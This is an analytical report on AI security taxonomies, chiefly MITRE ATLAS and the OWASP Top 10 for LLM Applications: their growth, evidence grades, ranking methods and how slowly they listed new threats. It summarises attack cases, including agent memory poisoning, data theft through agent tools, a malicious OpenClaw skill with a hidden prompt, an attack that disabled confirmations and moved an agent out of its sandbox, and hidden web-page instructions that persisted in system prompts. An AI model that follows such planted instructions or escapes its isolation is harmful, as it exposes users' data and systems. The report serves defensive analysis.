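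The grades describe the evidence for a technique, not how difficult it is. In release 2026.07, searching journals and conference papers for signs of how a company uses AI is graded only Feasible, while searching preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, is graded Demonstrated, even though anyone with a web browser can do both. Of the first seven entries in the file, two are Feasible, four are Demonstrated and one is Realized. These entries mostly concern the research an attacker does before an attack, so the proportions could be quite different in the rest of the catalogue.

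A grade also doesn't show how common a technique is. An attack one criminal tried once and an attack that happens every day are both graded Realized.

### Growth since 2021

The catalogue more than doubled in its first four years and then grew by another half in eight months:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
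| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 57 |

The first two rows come from MITRE's change log, with the earlier row taken from a mirror of MITRE (2021). The May 2026 counts of tactics and techniques come from *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived summary of the data file. The number of case studies for that month and the total of about 170 techniques and sub-techniques come from CyberDefenders.

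Other websites give conflicting figures. EC-Council, a training and certification company, counts 170 techniques because it includes sub-techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, from November 2025, and describes version 5.4.0, from February 2026, as adding more. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives 84 for version 5.4.0. Comparing MITRE's 66 techniques for September 2025 with EC-Council's 170 would suggest that ATLAS had gained 104 techniques, but it actually gained 35.

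MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly. The change log shows only three updates in 2024, in January, March and October. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026).

### How AI agents entered the catalogue

Many of the recent additions concern AI agents, which can browse the web, send emails or run programs with little supervision. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about agents. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on 14 of the 15, adapting material from its open-source list, the AI Agents Attack Matrix.

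In one of these techniques, AI Agent Context Poisoning, an attacker plants false information or instructions in the agent's memory, where they can affect later conversations. Other techniques exploit the agent's access to data and tools. Employees sometimes leave passwords in internal documents, and those documents may end up in a database that the agent searches to answer questions. An attacker who can talk to the agent may then only need to ask for the passwords. In Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the attacker gets the agent to send data out through a tool it is allowed to use, for example by putting the data in an email or a customer record. Security products may be unable to distinguish this from the agent's normal work.

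Zenity also contributed to the first update of 2026. According to Zenity, the new entries include stealing passwords through an agent's tools, placing malicious content where an agent will read it, and using an agent to destroy data. Another new technique, AI Agent Clickbait, covers web pages designed to lure an AI browser into clicking a link or copying code. Zenity illustrates it with a hypothetical company whose purchasing agent reads hidden instructions on a supplier's page, downloads a file and opens it with an internal tool.

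The technique AI Service API came instead from a case study of SesameOp, a backdoor that receives commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. The attacker's messages blend in with ordinary traffic to OpenAI. The attacker uses the AI service to control a compromised computer, and the target need not be an AI system. Including such cases helps defenders but extends ATLAS beyond attacks on AI.

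### From four OpenClaw cases to a map of techniques

On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act across a user's systems without continuous human oversight. The investigation covers four cases that security researchers had reported in the previous 15 days.

In the first, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the public internet. The agent's configuration file contained credentials, such as passwords or access keys, for other applications. The researcher could also make the agent use its "skills", add-ons that give it new abilities, by typing requests into the chat window. This led to full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran.

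The second case was a malicious skill that researchers placed on ClawdHub, a site where developers share skills. A hidden prompt in it could make the agent run any code the attacker wanted on the user's computer. The researchers also exploited flaws in an API to make the skill look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour. It is unclear how many real users downloaded it, since such flaws might also let someone inflate the count.

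The third attack started when the victim clicked a link. The malicious page used cross-site request forgery to send commands to OpenClaw on the victim's machine. Those commands turned off the requirement for user confirmation and moved the agent out of its isolated environment. The attacker could then run commands directly on the computer. The whole sequence took milliseconds. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25253. Cross-site request forgery was the weakness for which MITRE had found no exploited vulnerability in its 2025 data.

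In the last case, the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page, with text that imitated the special markers OpenClaw uses to structure its model's input. This tricked the model into running a script that added malicious instructions to the agent's future system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it commands from a remote server.

MITRE broke each case into steps, matched the steps to ATLAS techniques and combined them in one graph of possible attack routes. The graph shows which techniques recur on several routes. The report names direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of an agent's tools, and changes to its configuration as common techniques. MITRE's announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), calls such techniques "chokepoints" that adversaries rely on.

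The investigation also produced new entries, but it is hard to tell how many. The report counts seven techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but doesn't mark them in its table. At least five techniques in the table, including Modify AI Agent Configuration, were already in the September 2025 release. The report also describes all its techniques as demonstrated or realised elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with seven of them being unique to OpenClaw.

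Some of the entries may be hard to tell apart. The table gives the same description of OpenClaw's vulnerability for Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application, Drive-by Compromise and LLM Prompt Injection: web search results, messages and skills can inject instructions that the agent carries out. The first two belong to the tactic Initial Access and the third to Execution. An analyst with only this table could reasonably choose any of the three for HiddenLayer's web page.

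### What four cases can establish

The cases show that these attacks work. A single well-documented demonstration of an attack is enough for a company that uses OpenClaw to try it on its own system and fix whatever lets it through.

The four OpenClaw cases are much weaker evidence about what attackers usually do. Researchers carried out all four, and MITRE names no victims in its summaries. Researchers tend to look for new and dramatic attacks. The four cases also all appeared within ten days. Even a random sample of four would leave a lot of uncertainty. An attacker prompts the agent in three of the four cases, but if only a quarter of all attacks on OpenClaw involved prompting, a random sample of four would still include at least three such attacks about one time in twenty.

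A chokepoint in the strict sense is a step that every route has to pass through, so that blocking it stops them all. A technique can be common without meeting that test. The table below shows how three steps appear in MITRE's summaries:

| Case | Prompting the agent | Configuration or system prompt | Running code or commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels | Directly | Read | Yes |
| Malicious skill | Hidden in the skill | Not mentioned | Yes |
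| One-click attack | Not mentioned | Changed | Yes |
| Malicious web page | Hidden in the page | Changed | Yes |

A perfect defence against malicious prompts would probably not have stopped the one-click attack. Running code or commands is the only step common to all four attacks, but that is partly because the researchers set out to show how completely someone could take over an agent. An attacker who only wanted the credentials in the exposed configuration files could have stopped after reading them.

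The report recommends defences for most of the techniques, such as requiring a person to approve an agent's actions and restricting its tools when it handles untrusted content. For changes to the agent's configuration, one of the common techniques, it lists the defence as "Still Under Investigation", so when it was published it gave security teams no way to block them.

MITRE also proposes to use maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood", but the grades are not strong enough evidence for that. The report's table marks supply chain compromise and exfiltration through an agent's tools as Realized and the other techniques as Demonstrated. These grades are based partly on evidence from outside OpenClaw, so a Realized grade doesn't mean that anyone has used the technique against an OpenClaw user, let alone that such attacks are likely.

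The investigation's main advantage was speed. MITRE published it six days after the last of the four cases, whereas the ATT&CK entry on invisible text came more than a year after the first report it cites. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter announced that rapid-response reports would become a regular way to analyse major AI security events, and the OpenClaw investigation appears to have been the first. The risk is that attention goes to whatever is in the news, and a less publicised product with the same flaws may have to wait.

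### Who contributes, and what they gain

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense started a project called Secure AI in 2024 so that its member companies could help expand ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with helping to add more than 20 case studies and ten defences, as well as many of the new techniques. The project also created new forms that anyone can use to submit techniques, defences and case studies, and a filter that shows techniques by maturity.

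Sixteen companies contributed to the phase that ended in April 2026, including five banks, several security companies, Microsoft, Siemens and HCA Healthcare. The group is more international than ATT&CK's Advisory Council, with members from countries including Britain, Australia, Japan and Singapore. Microsoft is the only leading developer of AI models in the group. Such developers can see misuse of their own systems that customers can't.

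Companies such as Zenity know about new attacks early because they test agents for a living, and MITRE would probably have taken much longer to describe these attacks on its own. But Zenity's 14 entries made up an eighth of all techniques and sub-techniques in the September 2025 release, and the company has a commercial interest in what ATLAS lists, because a company that helps to write the list can make sure its own product matches it. On its website, Zenity tells security leaders that framework alignment is becoming a "procurement signal", meaning that buyers judge security products partly by how well they match ATLAS.

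This is more likely to make the catalogue uneven in detail than to make its entries wrong, and Zenity's original matrix is open for anyone to check. For example, ATLAS has a general technique for discovering an agent's configuration, with three sub-techniques for discovering its data sources, its tools and the events that activate it. If nobody sells a defence against some other kind of attack, fewer people have a reason to propose entries for it. The maturity grades help a little, because they let users set aside entries that rest on research alone.

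### What ATLAS still leaves out

In December 2025, researchers at Polytechnique Montréal looked for gaps in ATLAS. They collected 93 threats (26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers) and reported several that ATLAS lacked.

These numbers show where the researchers got each threat. They don't mean that ATLAS covers 28% of known threats, because a threat taken from a paper could also be in ATLAS. Measuring coverage would require comparing the other 67 threats with the full catalogue. ATLAS already had 30 techniques at its launch in 2021, so the 26 must be a selection or a count of something else, such as case studies.

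The gaps a study finds also depend on which ATLAS release it uses. A comparison with the September 2025 release would have missed the 35 techniques that MITRE had added by May 2026. Anyone using the study's list of gaps today would need to check each one against a current release first.

The network equipment company Cisco makes the more general criticism that ATLAS follows documented attacks and so lags behind new ones. The maturity grades partly address this. A laboratory result is enough for a Feasible entry, so MITRE doesn't have to wait for a victim, as it does with ATT&CK. Monthly releases should also shorten the delay between an attack's publication and its entry in ATLAS.

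But somebody still has to discover and document an attack before MITRE can list it, so a company with an unusual AI system can't assume that ATLAS includes the attacks that matter most to it. It would also need to go through the system part by part, asking what an attacker could do with each tool, data source and permission. This can turn up threats nobody has published, though it will also produce some that no attacker would bother with.

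## The OWASP list for language models: expert votes set against incident records

ATLAS grades the evidence for each technique but does not rank techniques by importance. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications does rank its risks, and experts set the order by vote in the first two editions. For the third, in August 2026, OWASP also counted recorded incidents, and the risk the experts had put first did not rank first by that count.

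### How the experts voted

Steve Wilson, who founded the project in 2023, later told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were still theoretical at the time. The first edition therefore relied on opinion. According to its introduction, nearly 500 people joined the project and more than 125 contributed actively. In about a month they wrote up 43 possible threats, which they cut to ten in several rounds of voting. Small teams then refined the entry for each risk, and the public could comment on the drafts.

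OWASP made the 2025 edition, released in November 2024, in much the same way, by collecting proposals, discussing them and voting. *OWASP Top 10 Risks to Secure LLM Applications* reports that the project has 600 experts from 18 countries, with 8,000 members in all. Hundreds of practitioners contributed to the 2026 edition.

These people are volunteers, not a random sample. Many, including Wilson, the chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, work for companies that sell security products. They know the attacks well, which is why they were asked, but they may pay less attention to failures that a security team doesn't normally handle, such as a chatbot that gives a customer wrong information about a refund.

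### What three editions kept and dropped

The table lists each risk under its latest name. The 2023 names come from version 1.1 of the first edition, which CrowdStrike summarises. The later ranks come from Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Earlier name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | |
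| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (2023) |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | Training Data Poisoning (2023) |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | Model Denial of Service (2023) |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | Overreliance (2023) |
| Hidden Context Exposure | – | 7 | 8 | System Prompt Leakage (2025) |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 | |
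| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | Insecure Output Handling (2023) |
| Insecure Plugin Design | 7 | – | – | |
| Model Theft | 10 | – | – | |

Between 2023 and 2025, three risks kept their names, five continued under new names and two lost their separate entries. Model Theft is now part of Unbounded Consumption, which includes copying a model by sending it large numbers of queries. Much of Insecure Plugin Design now falls under Excessive Agency, the risk that a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. The 2025 list added System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. The second concerns the databases that an application searches for passages to show the model.

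The next revision changed less. The 2026 edition kept all ten risks, moved eight and renamed one, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP replaced two entries in the list's first 15 months and none in the next 20, and eight of the ten original subjects still have an entry after three years. By that measure the list ages slowly, which is surprising given how much the technology changed in the same period.

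The ranks are less stable than the names. The eight risks kept in the first revision moved an average of 2.25 places, and the ten kept in the second moved an average of 1.8. Unbounded Consumption fell six places and then rose four. The spread of models that do a lot of expensive computation for each answer is a good reason for the rise, but swings this large could also mean the voters have no firm view about the lower half of the list.

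An entry can also keep its name while what it covers changes. In 2026 OWASP widened or reframed at least seven of the ten entries, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and instructions that stay in a model's memory after the conversation ends. Hidden Context Exposure used to cover only the system prompt and now covers everything the application shows the model but not the user, such as tool descriptions. The document grew from 46 pages to 122. A developer who checked an application against the 2025 list would have to check it again, even for entries whose names are the same.

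The numbers are even less dependable than the names. LLM06 meant Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. This may explain some of the odd labelling in OWASP's 2025 round-up of exploits, where LLM09 appeared as a kind of "overreliance", the category's name in the 2023 edition. Anyone recording one of these labels should include the year of the edition.

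It can be hard to tell which edition of the list is current. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on a Taiwanese IT forum, Eric (2026) describes finding the 2026 edition on OWASP's resources page while the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. The main page had not changed a week later.

### The separate list for agents

The list also looks stable because much of the new material went into a separate list. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP published on 9 December 2025. Its entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, include attackers redirecting an agent's goals, agents misusing their tools, and failures that spread from one agent to another. Adding these to the main list would have displaced several older risks.

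OWASP first stated the boundary between its LLM and agent lists in the 2026 edition. The LLM list applies when a model is a component of an application, and the agent list applies when the model is an actor that can use tools, remember things between sessions and set off further events. A program that summarises a document and shows the summary to a user clearly falls under the LLM list. An assistant that reads a customer's complaint, issues a refund and updates the accounts falls under the agent list.

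Many products and some of the entries are somewhere in between. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, quotes an example that OWASP added to its Prompt Injection entry. An attacker writes instructions in a support ticket or a bug tracker, where almost anyone can post. A user's AI model reads them and acts with that user's permissions, copying private code or database contents, which the attacker could not have done directly. The method is prompt injection, the damage depends on excessive agency, and the result is a disclosure of sensitive information. On the agent list, the same event looks like misuse of tools.

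OWASP's analysts use several labels for such cases. For the first quarter of 2026, they matched eight incidents to both lists, according to Claw Times. In one, attackers used Claude to help find targets and write exploits against Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of tax and voter data. OWASP labelled it Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure and, on the agent list, tool misuse. The Excessive Agency label is questionable because the attackers supplied the AI themselves. The agencies had not given too much power to a model of their own, so developers could not have prevented the attack by following the advice on excessive agency.

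### How OWASP counted incidents in 2026

For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. The project built classifiers, programs that read each record and sort it into a category. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

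The vote still has three-quarters of the weight and the incident records have one-quarter. The project's leaders said they favoured the vote because the list is meant to express a consensus, and because one unusual year of incidents might otherwise outweigh that consensus. They said a quarter was enough to move an entry "by a tier" when opinion and evidence differ widely.

The expert vote and the incident records agree on some risks. Sensitive Information Disclosure ranks second overall, and OWASP has the most confidence in that entry because the vote and the records fully agree on it. In OWASP (2026), the press release for the new edition, Michael Bargury of Zenity says the two "agree most clearly" on Excessive Agency. Zenity has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells security for agents, but Invicti makes the same point.

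The disagreements are much larger. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten if ranked on incident records alone. They placed misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the records. In the final list, prompt injection stayed first and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh.

Prompt injection could have missed the top ten only if OWASP sorted records into at least eleven categories. The number of categories matters because splitting a risk into several can lower its rank. If OWASP had counted direct injections, which the user types, separately from those hidden in outside text, each category would have had fewer records than the two combined.

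The 1,075 records that the classifiers could not sort may matter too. A vague record is more likely to mention that data leaked than how the attacker obtained it, so these records could include many prompt injections. If each record got one label, prompt injection can have had at most 603 of the 6,639 records, because at least ten other categories had as many or more. That limit would not apply if records could have several labels.

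Wilson's account does not name the databases, and neither it nor the press release gives an error rate for the classifiers. Without an error rate for each category, readers cannot tell how far to trust the order of the counts.

### Whether the weights give the published order

The simplest way to combine a vote and a count would be to average their ranks:

combined rank = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank in the records

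If prompt injection came first in the vote and twelfth in the records, its combined rank would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, where lower is better. Sensitive Information Disclosure would have a combined rank of 2 if it came second in both, and Excessive Agency would have 3 if it came third in both. The top three would then be disclosure, agency and injection. The order would be the same even if prompt injection came eleventh in the records, just outside the top ten, because its combined rank would be 3.5.

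The published order almost certainly did not come from averaging ranks. Averaging could produce that order under a far-fetched reading of "agree", in which disclosure came fourth in both the vote and the records and agency came fifth in both. Injection would then come first with an average of 3.5, but the risks that came second and third in the vote would have to finish below agency, which would require the runner-up to be fifteenth or lower in the records.

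Averaging scores under the stated weights (75% vote, 25% records) could put prompt injection first, provided that it won the vote by a wide margin. Suppose the top risk in the vote gets 100 points, the most frequent risk in the records gets 100, and the others get proportionally less. If prompt injection gets 100 for the vote and 10 for the records, its average is 77.5. Disclosure would rank above it with 80 for both, which averages 80, but below it with 70 for the vote and 80 for the records, which averages 72.5. In general, a risk that is behind in the records still ranks higher if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the records.

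With scores, however, influence depends on how widely the scores are spread as well as on the weights. If the experts rated every risk between 70 and 90 while the record scores ran from 0 to 100, the vote could separate two risks by at most 0.75 × 20 = 15 points and the records by 0.25 × 100 = 25. The records would then have more influence than the vote despite their smaller weight. Frequency outweighs severity in MITRE's Top 25 for a similar reason. A reader needs the scores for each risk to know how much the incidents counted in OWASP's ranking.

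Another possibility is that the editors made the final decision. The phrase "by a tier" suggests that they may have grouped the risks by importance before ordering them. Citadelo writes that expert opinion kept prompt injection in first place, and Invicti gives OWASP's explanation for the low count as the main reason it stayed there. If Invicti is right, the explanation helped decide the ranking, and OWASP would need a rule for when to excuse a low count. Improper Output Handling concerns applications that pass a model's answer to a browser or database without checking it. Developers have decades of experience in preventing that kind of mistake, so strong defences could suppress its count too, yet it fell from fifth to tenth.

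### Whether strong defences explain the low count

OWASP calls its explanation a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes it as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The logic is sound in principle, because good defenses can keep incidents low and still be needed.

Defences against prompt injection are known to fail. Two months before the new edition, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Wilson believes attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. The 2026 edition advises developers to assume that attacks will succeed and to make sure that nothing important breaks when they do.

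That advice suggests a better version of the explanation. Companies may fail to stop the injection but prevent an incident by limiting what a fooled model can do. Excessive agency, which means that a company has not limited what its model can do, should then be rare in the records, but it ranks near the top. Some companies have presumably contained their models well, but the explanation holds only if most of the companies that attackers try have done so.

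The explanation also fits breach records better than vulnerability databases. A good defence reduces breaches by stopping attacks from succeeding, but a vulnerability database records flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, has a CVE number although nobody has named a victim. Researchers who concentrate on prompt injection should find more such flaws, which should raise the count, at least until developers have fixed them. MITRE suggested that extra attention from researchers might explain the high rank of cross-site request forgery.

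Citadelo goes further and writes that exploitation of prompt injection in working products is "getting increasingly rare". But OWASP had no comparable count for 2025, and a count from a single edition can't show whether the number of exploits has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### Other explanations

Another possible explanation is that the records describe results better than causes. A company that discovers a leak knows what data got out but may never learn that a hidden instruction in an email caused it. Whoever writes the record will then describe the disclosure of information instead of its cause. Nong and colleagues found that even well-informed analysts do this with CWE labels.

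OWASP's diagram of the ten risks makes this explanation more plausible. Eric describes it as having three rings: ways into a system on the outside, things that make an attack worse in the middle, and three kinds of harm at the centre. The middle ring contains Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses and Improper Output Handling. By elimination, the harms must be Sensitive Information Disclosure, Misinformation and Unbounded Consumption, and the ways in must be Prompt Injection, Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning.

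One attack can therefore involve three of the ten "risks", and a classifier that chooses one label has to ignore the other two. If it tends to choose the harm, prompt injection will rank low and misinformation high, which is what OWASP found. Voters are more likely to think about how an attack begins, since that is where they would try to stop it. The two sources could then disagree even if both were accurate. This doesn't explain why Excessive Agency, which is not in the central ring, also ranked high in the records, though an agent that deletes the wrong files is easy to recognise from a description of the event.

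Errors by the classifiers could also lower the count. Suppose they label 300 of the 6,639 records as prompt injection, which is 4.5%. If they detect only half of the real cases and wrongly add 1% of the other records, the true share is:

(0.045 − 0.01) / (0.5 − 0.01) ≈ 0.07

That is about 480 records instead of 300, enough to move the risk up several places if the categories have similar counts. Making the correction requires measurements of both error rates. The language models that researchers have tested on ATT&CK labels often confused neighbouring categories, and OWASP's categories overlap more than most.

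Finally, the experts may overrate prompt injection. It ranked first in both earlier editions, and voters probably know that. It is also easier to demonstrate at a conference than a slow accumulation of wrong answers. Vendors that sell filters against it benefit when it ranks first. But the case for taking it seriously doesn't depend on the number of past incidents, because every application that reads outside text is exposed to it.

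### Data that could separate the explanations

These explanations make different predictions, so evidence that OWASP or its members could collect would help choose between them:

| Explanation | What to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences work | Attempted and successful injections, at companies with and without strong defences | Many attempts everywhere, but few successes where defences are strong |
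| Records omit causes | The origin of a random sample of data leaks and harmful agent actions | Many began with an injection that the record doesn't mention |
| Classifiers make errors | Their labels against those of two analysts working independently | They miss far more injections than they wrongly add |
| Experts overrate the risk | Losses by cause at companies that log their models' inputs | Injections cause little loss even where defences are weak |

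Checking the classifiers takes the least work, because OWASP already has the records. A simple random sample would be inefficient. If 4% of the records are prompt injections, a sample of 300 would contain only about 12. The analysts should sample more heavily from the categories where injections are likely to have been misclassified, such as disclosure and agency, and then adjust the results for the oversampling. They should also read the 1,075 records that the classifiers set aside.

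Measuring defences is harder because companies would have to report failed attacks, which they rarely have a reason to do. A company that switches on a new defence could compare successful injections before and after, but it would need equally good logs in both periods.

On the evidence so far, the records' weakness on causes looks like the best single explanation because it accounts for both large disagreements. The defence effect may also contribute, but OWASP has not shown that it is large enough to explain a fall from first place to below tenth.

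### Why misinformation ranks so high

In OWASP's list, misinformation is false or misleading model output that is credible enough for a person or program to act on. It does not require an attacker. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent serious vulnerability, which an engineer wastes three hours investigating. Such mistakes can do more damage when a model's answers automatically trigger further actions than when they appear in a chat window.

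Invicti concludes from the low vote that security teams have not caught up with this danger. That may be right, but voters could also have ranked wrong answers low because they regard them as a product fault that another department should fix. In that case, the low vote would not show that they think wrong answers are rare.

The high count in the records is also doubtful. The word "misinformation" also describes fake news videos and cloned voices that people make deliberately with AI. A classifier could easily file these under the same heading, although they are uses of AI against the public rather than failures of an application. OWASP's 2025 round-up had already used this category, then numbered LLM09, as a catch-all, but there is no sign that those labels influenced the 2026 classifiers.

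### Whether flaws and harms belong in one count

A more basic problem with the count is that its two kinds of source record different things. A flaw listed in a vulnerability database may have harmed thousands of people or nobody, and one flawed product may account for many entries in a database of AI harms. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote shows what worries practitioners and the incident data show what has caused real harm. His description of the incident data is true only of the records from the harm database.

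A public dataset of about the same size uses the word "incident" broadly. Its documentation, *genai incidents*, allows entries for real attacks and misuse, disclosed vulnerabilities, credible research demonstrations and red-team findings. The dataset's index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, has more than 7,000 entries, which its compilers also match to both OWASP lists. The dataset is useful for finding examples of a risk but much less useful for measuring how often the risk leads to harm, because a demonstration on a researcher's laptop and the theft of a country's tax records each count as one entry.

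Pooling also makes the ranking depend on how many records come from each source. Vulnerability databases will contain few cases of misinformation, since a wrong answer is not normally a flaw with a CVE number. Suppose that disclosure makes up 20% of recorded flaws and 10% of recorded harms, and misinformation makes up 1% of the flaws and 50% of the harms. The totals for two mixtures of 6,000 records would be:

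| Risk | 5,000 flaws and 1,000 harms | 3,000 flaws and 3,000 harms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 1,100 | 900 |
| Misinformation | 550 | 1,530 |

Disclosure is twice as common as misinformation in the first mixture, but misinformation is well ahead in the second. The order changes only because the analysts took different numbers of records from each database, not because the risks differ. OWASP could change its ranking next year just by adding a second harm database.

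It would be better to count flaws, confirmed attacks and harms separately and publish a ranking for each. MITRE already does something similar, with separate CWE lists for common and exploited weaknesses. A developer choosing what to test before a release could use OWASP's ranking of flaws, while an insurer would care more about harms.

Separate rankings would also allow a fair test of the experts. OWASP (2026) quotes Wilson as describing the new edition as a test of the community's expertise against real incidents, but the incident records helped determine the final order, so they can't also be used to confirm it. A time-split test of the August 2026 vote, with that year's incident counts as the baseline, would show whether the vote should keep three-quarters of the weight.

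## How long prompt injection and AI-run intrusions took to enter the catalogues

Prompt injection has been first on OWASP's list since the first edition in 2023, but MITRE did not add a technique for it to ATT&CK until October 2026. It added intrusions run largely by AI much faster, within about six months of the main public report on each. These delays are hard to interpret without knowing what MITRE was waiting for.

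### Dating prompt injection

Entry lag runs from the first public description of a threat, but prompt injection has several possible starting dates. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022 and called it "command injection". The programmer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" that September. A 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and others described the indirect form, in which the instructions come from outside material such as a web page. The table below starts from September 2022. Starting from Cefalu's report would add four months to every lag.

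The first malicious use of prompt injection is harder to date. People used it to play pranks on chatbots in 2022, and researchers have staged many attacks since, but neither group meant harm. June 2025 is a reasonable choice, when researchers reported the malware file with hidden text for AI virus scanners that OWASP included in its round-up that year. The file's author clearly had bad intentions, although there is no known victim. Someone may well have used prompt injection maliciously earlier without anyone noticing.

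| Taxonomy | Date of entry | Months after public description | Months after malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 2023 | 11 | −22 |
| MITRE ATLAS | October 2023 | 13 | −20 |
| NIST AI 100-2, first edition | January 2024 | 16 | −17 |
| CWE (CWE-1427) | November 2024 | 26 | −7 |
| NIST AI 100-2, 2025 edition | March 2025 | 30 | −3 |
| ATT&CK v20 | October 2026 | 49 | 16 |

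A negative number means that the entry came before the malicious use. Only ATT&CK was late by that measure.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, covered both direct and indirect prompt injection in its first edition, which NIST numbered 2023 but published in January 2024. The security company PurpleSec describes the 2025 edition as expanding the material on generative AI and listing direct prompt injection as NISTAML.018. Dating prompt injection's entry to that edition would overstate NIST's lag by 14 months.

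MITRE's summary of ATT&CK v20 mentions only "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". A Japanese news article by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, reports that the additions include prompt injection and the removal of data by AI agents.

### What held the entries up

ATT&CK accepts only techniques that attackers have used, and this rule can explain the 33 months from September 2022 to June 2025. MITRE's next major release, v18, came four months later, in October 2025. Neither the rule nor the release schedule explains the remaining 12 months, or two more releases.

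Those 12 months drop to zero if MITRE didn't regard one malware file as enough evidence. On 18 March 2026, the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) warned that attackers were "already testing" prompt injection to steal information and get into systems. This was probably too late for v19, because MITRE created one of that release's new AI-related techniques on 25 March, about five weeks before publication, so the content must have been close to final. If there wasn't enough evidence until March 2026, the evidence rule accounts for 42 months and the release schedule for the other seven.

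MITRE may also have thought that prompt injection belonged in ATLAS, its existing catalogue of attacks on AI, rather than in ATT&CK. Analysts who needed a MITRE label for prompt injection could find one in ATLAS from October 2023.

None of the other taxonomies requires a real attack, so their delays have different causes. OWASP's lag is the easiest to explain because the project started only in 2023 and included prompt injection in its first edition.

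The delay at ATLAS is harder to excuse, because the catalogue had existed since 2021 and a research result was enough for an entry. MITRE's release history shows updates in October 2022 and in January, February and April 2023, none of which included prompt injection. The October 2022 update may have come too soon after Willison's description to include it, but the other three did not. The six-month gap before the October 2023 release could explain some of the delay. MITRE spent the rest noticing the threat, agreeing on an entry or working on something else, and the dates don't show which.

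NIST publishes AI 100-2 as a report, so it can add new attacks only in a new edition. It released a draft for public comment in March 2023 and published the final version ten months later. Much of its 16-month lag therefore looks like time spent on ordinary committee work.

CWE took longest of the four. Its maintainers had to set up a working group on AI, and they also had a harder job than OWASP or ATLAS because CWE lists mistakes, and prompt injection is an attack. In the finished entry, MITRE calls prompt injection an "attack-oriented term" that applies "whether due to this weakness or other weaknesses". CWE could not add an entry until someone had worked out what the developer does wrong, though that may not have needed two years.

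### Two campaigns and the release calendar

ATT&CK also has entries for campaigns, which MITRE defines as intrusion activity over a specific period with shared targets and objectives. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an espionage group it calls GTG-1002, probably linked to China, had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations that September.

The second campaign, the Mexican breach that OWASP also classified, ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* describes a single attacker who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records. The security company Gambit published its full report on 10 April 2026, after giving the victims time to respond.

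| Campaign | Attack began | Main public report | Entry in ATT&CK | Months from report to entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | September 2025 | November 2025 | v19, 28 April 2026 | 5 |
| Mexican government breach | December 2025 | April 2026 | v20, 13 October 2026 | 6 |

MITRE's release schedule accounts for nearly all of both lags. Anthropic's report came about two weeks after v18, and MITRE included the campaign in the next major release. Gambit's report came 18 days before v19, when that release must have been almost finished. The evidence rule caused no delay after either report, because both described attacks on real victims. Gambit had a good reason to wait, but its decision did cause some delay outside MITRE.

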